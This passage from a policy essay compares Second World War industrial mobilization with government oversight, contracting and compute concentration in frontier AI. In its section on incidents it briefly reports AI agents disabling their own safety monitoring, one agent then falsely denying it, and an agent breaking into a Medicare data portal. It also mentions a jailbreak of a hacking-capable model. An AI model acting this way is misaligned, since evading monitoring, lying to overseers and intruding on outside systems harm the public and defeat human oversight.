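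Frontier labs test their own models and let some outsiders test them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with the main American labs, and private groups such as METR run their own evaluations. The outsiders mostly depend on the labs for early access, and each lab decides how much time and information they get. This resembles the "A" rating at Lockland, where the company did the checking and a small outside staff sampled it.

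In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that created a 30-day process for the government to examine frontier models before release. According to the Cairo Review, labs take part voluntarily, officials run classified tests under a promise of confidentiality, and the order rejects licensing. The White House had withdrawn an earlier version in late May. Axios reported that some officials had wanted first access to new models without the power to block them, which is roughly what the signed order provides.

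Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access whatever the order says. That expectation makes the review stronger in practice than on paper, but it gives an inspector little protection. Officials who find a serious flaw on day 29 can ask the lab to wait but have no power to make it wait. The wartime Army had that power at Lockland and for a long time did not use it, so legal authority alone would not be enough either. An agency that also buys the model, as the Pentagon does, would have the same reason to accept it as the Army had for accepting engines.

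The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 came within days. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills. The government temporarily restricted access, saying it had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards, but it published no evidence. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. According to public reports, Amazon's cloud division raised the alarm.

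Amazon had conflicting interests as an inspector of Fable 5. It rents Anthropic the computing that the model runs on and owns part of the company, but it also sells competing models, so it had reasons both to protect Fable 5 and to hurt it. It was also one of the few parties that could see how people were using the model, and The Cairo Review expects cloud companies to become something close to regulators for that reason. The senators who investigated Lockland tested the Army's account by questioning 16 witnesses, and they published their findings. Nobody outside has been able to do the same for Fable 5, and it is still unclear whether the restriction was a sensible precaution or an overreaction.

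### Indemnity for AI developers

DuPont would probably have refused to take on Hanford without indemnity, and an AI lab might likewise refuse a dangerous government project, such as a model for finding weaknesses in foreign networks, without it. The law already allows such indemnity. Since 1958 the Pentagon and several other agencies have been able to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks that insurance does not cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gives similar protection to companies that run the government's nuclear sites.

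Indemnity gives a company one less reason to be careful, because it no longer pays when outsiders are harmed. In 1988 Congress addressed this at the nuclear sites by keeping the indemnity but allowing the Energy Department to fine most contractors for breaking safety rules, so that victims could collect from the government and careless companies would still lose money. An AI indemnity could copy that arrangement, but it would need safety rules specific enough to enforce, like those at nuclear sites, and AI labs mostly don't have them.

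Contractors also have a defence that requires no special clause. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned the death of a Marine helicopter pilot. The Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose known dangers. A lab would have difficulty meeting the first condition, because nobody can write a precise specification for what a large model will do.

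### Incidents and secrecy

Hanford's secrecy hid the iodine from the public, and wartime secrecy also hid dangers from workers. The Army did not let staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plants know what the material was for. The physicist Richard Feynman writes in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985) that visitors from Los Alamos found workers, unaware of the hazard, storing uranium in quantities that could have started a chain reaction. The Army agreed to inform them after Los Alamos said it could not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety.

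OpenAI has been fairly open about its failures. By mid-October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Fortune, October 2026). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

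Disclosure was slower when the incident harmed another party. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

A lab that looks for incidents and reports them will have a longer list than one that does neither, just as a careful plant may record more injuries, so OpenAI's nineteen published cases don't show that it is the most dangerous lab. Comparing labs would require a common rule on what to report and by when. The government's 30-day review can't supply one because its results are confidential, so a lab with the same flaw as a competitor would not learn of it from the review. Putting frontier work behind military classification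 would leave labs knowing even less about each other's flaws, and would make it harder for employees to report problems the way the inspectors at Lockland did.

### Anthropic's delay, and whether rated orders would allow one

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic paid for the delay, and no contract reimbursed it.

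The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every 14 to 21 that Anthropic waits. The estimate comes from a model with many assumptions, but one would expect a small effect when one lab slows a single run, keeps up its other research and has rivals who don't stop. The delay does very little to slow the field, but it seems more useful as preparation because it gives Anthropic six weeks to secure its systems.

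A company under rated orders could still put off training a new model, within limits. A priority rating does not require a lab to begin training a model that nobody has ordered, so Anthropic could have delayed a commercial model even while it owed the Pentagon access to an existing one. But the government's order would come first for computing power, and if chips were short, the lab might have to take them from its safety tests.

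If the government ordered the new model itself, the delivery date would matter most. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier that cannot meet the requested date must say so and offer the earliest date it can meet. A lab could include testing in that date, and officials, who know less about the work, would struggle to prove that it needed less time. After accepting a date, the lab would have to report and explain any delay, including a pause for safety. It could ask for more time, but the official deciding would be the customer who had used a priority rating to get the model sooner. A wilful breach of the rules is a crime. DuPont settled its indemnity and fee before committing itself, and a lab that wanted the right to stop would likewise have to write it into the contract before accepting the order.

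## Concentration during the war and industry structure after it

Officials who needed weapons quickly bought most of them from large companies. The fullest count is in *Economic Concentration and World War II* (1946), a report by the Smaller War Plants Corporation, which Congress had created to get war work for small manufacturers. Between June 1940 and September 1944 the government placed about $175 billion of prime contracts with some 18,500 companies. The top 10 received about 30 percent of the money, the top 33 received just over half, and the top 100 received 67.2 percent. General Motors alone received almost 8 percent.

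### How the share changed as orders grew

Contracts were even more concentrated at the start. Of the more than $11 billion awarded between June and December 1940, 20 firms received 60 percent and 100 firms received 86.4 percent, according to the War Production Board's official history, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Neglect of small business at the start of WWII* (2020).

The claim that the 56 largest corporations received three-quarters of war contracts is often quoted for the whole war but seems to come from this early period. It appears in Macmillan's textbook chapter *Financing the War*. Time reported in 1941 that six companies held 31.3 percent of a year's Army and Navy supply contracts and another 50 held 43 percent, a total of 74.3 percent for 56 companies. The share of any fixed number of firms fell as orders outgrew what those firms could make.

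Prime contract figures also overstate how much the big companies made themselves. When the Smaller War Plants Corporation surveyed 252 large contractors in 1943, it found that they passed on about a third of their contracts' value to subcontractors. Three-quarters of that third went to other firms with more than 500 employees, so small firms got about 8 percent of the total contract value.

Research money went to even fewer companies. Sixty-eight firms received about two-thirds of what the government spent in industrial laboratories, and ten received nearly 40 percent. In more than 90 percent of these contracts, the company kept the patents and the government got a free licence for its own use. Senator James Murray, who presented the 1946 report to the Senate, objected that taxpayers had paid for the research. Universities were funded separately. The Office of Scientific Research and Development,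 which ran most weapons research outside the armed services, signed over 800 contracts with non-profit institutions, worth more than $330 million, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

### Why officers chose large firms

In 1940, purchasing officers were personally accountable for whether their contracts were filled, and congressional investigators had reminded them of it. One order to General Motors was quicker to write than fifty to machine shops, and easier to defend if it went wrong. Large firms also had engineers who could work from incomplete drawings, accountants who could satisfy government auditors, and staff in Washington who could chase steel allotments. Some early rules directly favoured large firms. Bokel and Clark describe the "educational orders" of 1938, which paid manufacturers to learn how to make weapons and went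 only to firms that officials judged large enough for big wartime contracts.

Politics seems to have mattered less. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf, 2017) compared contract spending across states and found that a state's industrial capacity in 1939, especially in aircraft, predicted spending well, while its importance in the presidential election hardly did. The study compared states, so it can't rule out favours to particular companies.

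Kaen (2011), in *World War II prime defence contractors*, used share returns to test whether the government favoured its contractors. If contractors had received unusually good terms, their shareholders should have done better than others. Kaen compared contractors' returns from 1938 to 1950 with those of the whole market and of other firms in the same industries, and found little sign that they were higher. Because the period runs five years past the war, the returns should also reflect lasting advantages that investors could see, such as cheap plants. But a company can become much bigger without making its owners richer than average, so the result does not settle whether the war concentrated industry.

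In March 1942 Roosevelt approved an arrangement under which the Attorney General would postpone antitrust cases that the War and Navy Departments thought would interfere with production.

### The weak remedies

Congress tried to spread war contracts among more firms. A law of March 1940 let the Army split an order among the three lowest bidders. On 11 June 1942 Congress created the Smaller War Plants Corporation with $150 million of capital, less than a tenth of one percent of the value of the prime contracts placed by 1944. The corporation could lend to small firms, lease them machinery, and take a prime contract itself and divide it among them. That work depended on procurement officers who had little reason to help, and the corporation had three chairmen in its first two years.

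The law that created the corporation to help small firms compete also protected companies, including large ones, from antitrust prosecution if the head of the War Production Board certified that their joint action served the war effort.

According to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, the corporation closed on 28 January 1946, the same month its staff finished the report on concentration. Its lending powers passed to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation and ended in 1947.

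### The Surplus Property Act

The other chance to change the structure of industry came when the government sold its factories. The Surplus Property Act of October 1944 directed officials to strengthen small business and discourage monopoly, but also to get a fair return and restore private ownership quickly. These aims conflicted because the firm already running a plant could usually pay the most and start soonest, since it had the workforce and often the neighbouring mill.

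Earlier contracts limited the choice, because many wartime leases, like Packard's, included an option to buy. Officials had begun signing those leases four years before Congress wrote its competition policy. Time reported in 1946 that the 250 largest corporations operated two-thirds of the country's manufacturing facilities, including $8.9 billion of usable federal plants on which they held options.

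Much of this property was worth competing for. The Senate committee that investigated war production argued in *Investigation of the National Defense Program* that most war plants could make peacetime goods, and that rubber and aviation fuel plants could do so without changes.

### Aluminium: three producers instead of one

Early in the war, the government began to break Alcoa's monopoly of primary aluminium (metal smelted from ore) by lending Reynolds Metals, a foil maker, money to build two smelters of its own. But Alcoa ran most of the government-owned plants.

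In March 1945 a federal appeals court ruled that Alcoa had illegally monopolized the aluminium ingot market. The judges did not order a break-up, because nobody yet knew who would own the government's plants. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1950), the appeals court reasoned that dissolution "is not a penalty but a remedy", and that the industry might not need it once the plants had gone to competitors.

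Finding competitors for Alcoa was hard. According to Time, Attorney General Tom Clark told Congress that the government's $670 million of plants could not compete with an intact Alcoa because they had been built in a hurry, often hundreds of miles apart, and many were designed to supply Alcoa's own mills. Clark wanted to break up Alcoa. Stuart Symington, who ran the disposal agency, instead proposed subsidizing rivals through leases that gave the operator 15 percent of the profits and left the government with most of the losses.

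Two contract terms, an exit clause and a patent licence, then decided the matter. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation offered to let Alcoa keep running seven plants, which had cost $250 million, if it agreed to give them up on 60 days' notice. Alcoa refused, and the agency cancelled leases that would have lasted until 1947 and 1948 (Time). The biggest government plant for alumina, the refined ore that smelters need, used a process Alcoa had patented, and in January 1946 Alcoa agreed to license it without royalties.

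Reynolds and Henry Kaiser, the shipbuilder, leased the plants and later bought them. By the end of the 1940s Alcoa had about half of American primary capacity, Reynolds about 30 percent and Kaiser a little under 20. In 1950 the district court declined to break Alcoa up, but it ordered the main shareholders to choose between Alcoa and its Canadian sister company. It also struck out a clause that made Reynolds and Kaiser hand their own improvements back to Alcoa.

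It helped that aluminium demand was growing fast and that public dams could supply cheap power. Magnesium had less of both advantages. The government also owned nearly all of the magnesium industry at the end of the war, but most of its plants closed and Dow Chemical was soon the only producer again.

### Steel: the operator kept the plant

US Steel had built and run the Geneva works in Utah for the government. In 1946 it bought the plant and its inventory for $47.5 million, about 24 cents on the dollar. The Attorney General did not object. The purchase raised US Steel's share of steelmaking capacity in the western states from about 17 to 39 percent.

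US Steel got its western mill, Geneva, for a quarter of what it had cost to build, while Kaiser, its new rival in the region, still owed the full price of his. Kaiser had built a mill at Fontana, California, with more than $100 million borrowed from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. He asked the agency to reduce the loan to reflect the war's effect on the plant's value, but it refused. US Steel's defenders had reasonable arguments for the Geneva sale. The plant was far from the coast and made plate and structural steel for ships that were no longer being built, and US Steel promised to spend tens of millions of dollars converting it. A weaker owner might have closed it.

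### Rubber: the state held on for ten years

The government kept most of its synthetic rubber plants until 1955. Tyre, oil and chemical companies ran them for the government, which sold the rubber. Officials feared losing Asian rubber again, and the Korean War prolonged that fear.

Patents were an obstacle to synthetic rubber production from the beginning. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights to German synthetic rubber through its agreements with IG Farben. In December 1941, Standard and the four largest tyre makers agreed to share patents and technical information under government supervision. In March 1942, Standard settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license the patents free for the rest of the war.

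Pooling let every plant use the same recipe, which was a large part of why output rose so quickly. It probably discouraged innovation later. The economist Robert Solo, who studied the programme in the 1950s, argued that companies put little of their best work into a pool that passed every improvement to their rivals.

A 1953 law set the terms of sale. A commission had to find buyers who would leave the industry competitive, the Attorney General had to review the result, and Congress could reject it. Most of the plants went to the companies that had been running them, as Geneva had, but there were many of these companies and none had a dominant share.

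| | Aluminium | Steel (Geneva) | Synthetic rubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime operator | Mostly Alcoa | US Steel | Many tyre, oil and chemical firms |
| Buyer | Two rivals of the operator | The operator | Mostly the operators |
| Patents | Alcoa licensed its process free | No special terms | Wartime pool |
| How the operator's hold ended | Government cancelled the leases in 1945 | It did not end | Sale in 1955 under a special law |
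| Result | One producer became three | The largest firm grew in the West | Several sellers |

*Planning for Peace* (Cain and Neumann, 1981) concludes that the disposal programme did not reduce concentration overall, and that war need not increase it. It argues that the time to pursue goals like competition is during mobilization, when the government decides who builds and runs each plant, and that doing so costs substantially more. Aluminium fits the claim about timing poorly, since competition there came from disposal. It fits the claim about cost well, because the public absorbed the gap between what the plants cost and what Reynolds and Kaiser paid.

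### What war plants and research contracts did in the long run

The location of wartime plants had lasting effects, separate from the question of who owned them. The economists Andrew Garin and Jonathan Rothbaum studied large publicly financed plants that the government had placed outside the main industrial cities for fear of attack. Because the locations were chosen for security, the plants did not simply go to places that were about to boom anyway. Counties that received plants had more manufacturing jobs, which paid relatively well, than similar counties for decades afterward. Men born in the plant counties before the war earned about $1,200 a year more as adults, in 2020 dollars, or 2.5 percent, and men from poorer families gained most. Garin and Rothbaum attribute the gain mainly to better jobs nearby rather than better childhoods.

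Taylor Jaworski (2017) found no sign that counties in the American South with more war investment grew faster afterwards. This need not conflict with Garin and Rothbaum's result, because Jaworski counted all investment in one poor region, including additions to existing plants, while they studied very large new plants across the country. Even so, a war factory would not necessarily transform its town.

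Data centres would have an even smaller effect. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant employed about 42,000 people at its peak, while a large data centre usually employs at most a few hundred once construction ends. The gains Garin and Rothbaum measured came through wages, which an AI campus pays to far fewer people.

Research contracts are the closer comparison. In a 2023 article, Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced the inventions that came out of work for the Office of Scientific Research and Development. They sorted American patents by county and technology, such as radar in a particular county, and compared combinations that had received a lot of wartime research money with those that had received little. The two sets had similar patenting trends before the war, but by 1970 the heavily funded clusters were producing roughly 40 to 50 percent more patents a year. New firms and high-technology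 jobs followed.

The office chose contractors for their ability, so some of those places might have pulled ahead without its contracts. Similar prewar trends make that less likely but don't rule it out. If the result holds, a few years of concentrated research spending fixed the location of an industry for at least a generation, even though the office closed in 1947.

### Whether the war made industry more concentrated

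The 1946 report showed that the share of manufacturing jobs at firms with fewer than 500 employees fell from 52 percent in 1939 to 38 percent in 1944. But 1944 was the peak of war production, when the government was buying bombers and had banned or restricted many of the things small firms made. Time magazine noted that the report's figures mostly stopped in that year, and that the Commerce Department had since counted a net gain of 400,000 firms.

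In the Federal Trade Commission's series, the 100 largest manufacturers held about 42 percent of manufacturing assets in 1939 and about 38 percent in 1947, after reconversion. Their share had risen to nearly half by 1968, mostly through growth and mergers in the 1950s and 1960s. The war may have given big companies cash and plants that made later purchases easier, but nobody has shown that clearly.

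Over the long run, concentration rose in peacetime as well as in wartime. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon et al. find that the top 0.1 percent of American corporations held 47 percent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 88 percent recently. The number of corporations has grown, so the top 0.1 percent now contains many more firms than it did. Four years of war contracts cannot by themselves explain such a long trend, and critics in 1946 would have had reason to worry about rising concentration even without those contracts.

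The war's effect on concentration varied by industry. It ended the aluminium monopoly but strengthened US Steel in the West, so the national average is a poor guide to what a government buildout does to any one industry.

### Firms that could not leave the military market

The military market itself stayed concentrated after 1945, with an interruption.

| Period | Share of military prime contracts going to the top 100 firms |
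|---|---|
| June–December 1940 | 86.4% |
| June 1940–September 1944 | 67.2% |
| One year during the Korean War | 61.5% |
| Fiscal year 1958 | 74.2% |
| Fiscal year 1960 | 73.4% |
| Fiscal year 1993 | 61.5% |

The Korean War figure comes from Time, the 1958 and 1960 figures from a Pentagon list, *100 Companies and 118 Subsidiary Corporations*, and the last figure from the Department of Defense. Each series leaves out contracts below a cut-off, which ranges from $10,000 to $50,000, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. The rise to 74 percent in 1958 probably reflects the move to missiles and jets, which few firms could build.

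General Motors took about 8 percent of contracts in both wars and went back to making cars each time. Aircraft makers had no comparable civilian business to return to. Five of the ten largest wartime contractors were aircraft companies, and when orders collapsed in 1945, some of them tried making canoes and light planes for private owners, without much success. Military orders rescued them from 1948. The government had also kept ownership of many of the factories they used. Losman and colleagues estimate that it still owned about a third of the aircraft industry's facilities in the 1990s.

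Being a large contractor during the war did not guarantee a company's position afterwards. Curtiss-Wright was the second-largest contractor of the war but faded within a decade because it fell behind in jet engines. The aircraft industry, however, remained dependent on one customer, the government. An AI lab that sells to hundreds of millions of people has a broad civilian market, as General Motors did, but a lab that built models only for the Pentagon would be more like an aircraft maker, and its executives would have a strong incentive to argue for the next programme.

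### Who holds the computing power now

Ownership of AI computing is already more concentrated than war contracting was. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion of company and government spending on data centres worldwide. A handful of companies would therefore account for about two-thirds of the spending, the same share of war contracts that 100 firms held. Nearly three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana.

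Use of AI chips is less concentrated than ownership, because cloud companies rent chips to labs. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the use of 11 percent of the chips, and the five leading American developers together had the use of about 40 percent. Rentals like Anthropic's from xAI can shift those shares within months, whereas war plants did not change hands that easily.

To see how government direction would change these shares, suppose the other four developers each hold about 7 percent. (Their actual shares differ, but that doesn't affect Epoch AI's total.) Suppose also that the world's stock of AI chips doubles over the next year and that, without intervention, each developer keeps its share.

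| Design | Largest developer | Top two | Other three | Public facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 11% | 18% | 22% | 0% |
| One national project takes over all five | 40% | n/a | n/a | 0% |
| Two contractors with rated orders get three-quarters of the five's new chips | 13% | 24% | 16% | 0% |
| A public facility takes a tenth of all new chips | 10% | 17% | 21% | 5% |

Only the national project would substantially change the industry's structure in one step. Priority ratings for two contractors would seem to have little effect in the first year, since the leader would gain only two points. But the other three labs would fall from 22 to 16 percent, and after another year or two of priority ratings they might not be able to train competitive models. Wartime contracting concentrated industry in this way, and the field could shrink to two labs without any official deciding that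 it should.

A public facility does little to reduce the leaders' dominance, but it matters to people who now have almost no computing power, such as university researchers and safety testers. A facility with 5 percent of the world's chips would also be enormous. The 100,000-chip machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory would have had under 2 percent of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025, assuming each of its chips does the work of about two and a half H100s.

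### Terms that would decide the outcome for AI

A government could license a trained model to as many companies as it liked, because the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up, are a file that can be copied, whereas a wartime smelter could go to Reynolds or Kaiser but not both. Licensing could therefore create competitors in AI, as plant sales did in aluminium, at far less cost. It would also be riskier, since each copy gives thieves another chance to steal the model, and sharing a dangerous model with more companies doesn't make it safer.

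Such a licence would lose value as fast as the model it covered. The site, the power supply and the staff's knowledge of how to train the next model last longer. Alcoa's free licence was useful because it covered the process and not just a stock of metal. A government that paid for a frontier model could require the lab to share its training methods with other contractors, as the rubber companies did. Labs guard those methods more closely than almost anything else, and Solo's criticism of the rubber pool would apply, because a lab that must share its best ideas has less reason to use them in the government's project.

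Access to computing power would need its own rules. Reynolds and Kaiser could not have run their smelters without alumina and cheap public power. Similarly, a small lab with free model weights could do little with them if two contractors had first claim on every new chip. Where the government pays for a shared computing facility, it could reserve a fixed share of time for outsiders and have someone other than the operator allocate it. The Energy Department already awards time on its largest supercomputers through competitions.

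Exit terms are the hardest to add to an agreement later. The government could move the aluminium plants to new owners because it could end Alcoa's leases, but US Steel was already the natural buyer of the Geneva steel plant by the time the question of ownership came up. An agreement with an AI lab could set a date when exclusive rights lapse and let the government change operators at short notice. Labs would charge for these terms, or refuse them as Alcoa did. The government would be in a better bargaining position before a lab had moved its staff and software into the government's facility.

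### The argument over a single Western project

Some people favor the most concentrated option, merging the leading labs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would do this by the end of the decade, and thought it should. He argued that start-ups cannot protect their models from Chinese intelligence and that a company's chief executive should not control such powerful weapons.

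In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), researchers at Forethought, a group in Oxford, weighed three effects of centralizing AGI development and tentatively concluded that it would be a mistake. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.

A merger would end the race among Western labs and might widen the lead over China, which could give the project time to be careful. But it would also remove the competition that has driven those labs' progress, and it might push Beijing to race harder. Forethought considered the net effect unclear. Pooling the labs' chips would bring a one-off gain of about a year, which does little to change that.

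Security also favors a single project less clearly than Aschenbrenner suggests. One project could concentrate guards and money on one set of weights, but it would be a more valuable target, and a rival state might attack it sooner and harder. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that a bid for an AI monopoly would invite sabotage by countries that feared the result.

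The effect on power decided the question for Forethought. If there were several labs, a government or chief executive who wanted to misuse the best model would face competitors with models nearly as good, a check that would be missing if there were only one project.

Supporters have a good reply on safety, that a single project could stop all the leading American work with one decision, while a pause by one lab, like Anthropic's, hardly slows the field. Whether a single project would stop depends on who was in charge and how much they feared China. At Lockland, the Army acted only after inspectors had gone to the Senate, which gives some reason to doubt that it would. An engineer who saw a problem in a merged project would have no rival employer to move to, and few outsiders would understand the work.

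The argument about power is strong, but it depends on competitors being able to keep up. If priority ratings or the cost of computing left only two labs, both dependent on the Pentagon, much of the check on power would disappear even without a merger. Opponents of a single project therefore have as much reason to care about how the government allocates chips and contracts as about any plan to nationalize the labs.

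Most allies in a "Western" project would bring few chips, but they would bring things the United States cannot easily replace, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, and they would want a say in return. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have suggested as a model Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. The American partner began with 61 percent of the shares and ran the system. But Washington accepted a time limit on its control while it still had nearly all the technology. The founding agreements were explicitly temporary and committed the members to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973 and ended the American veto.
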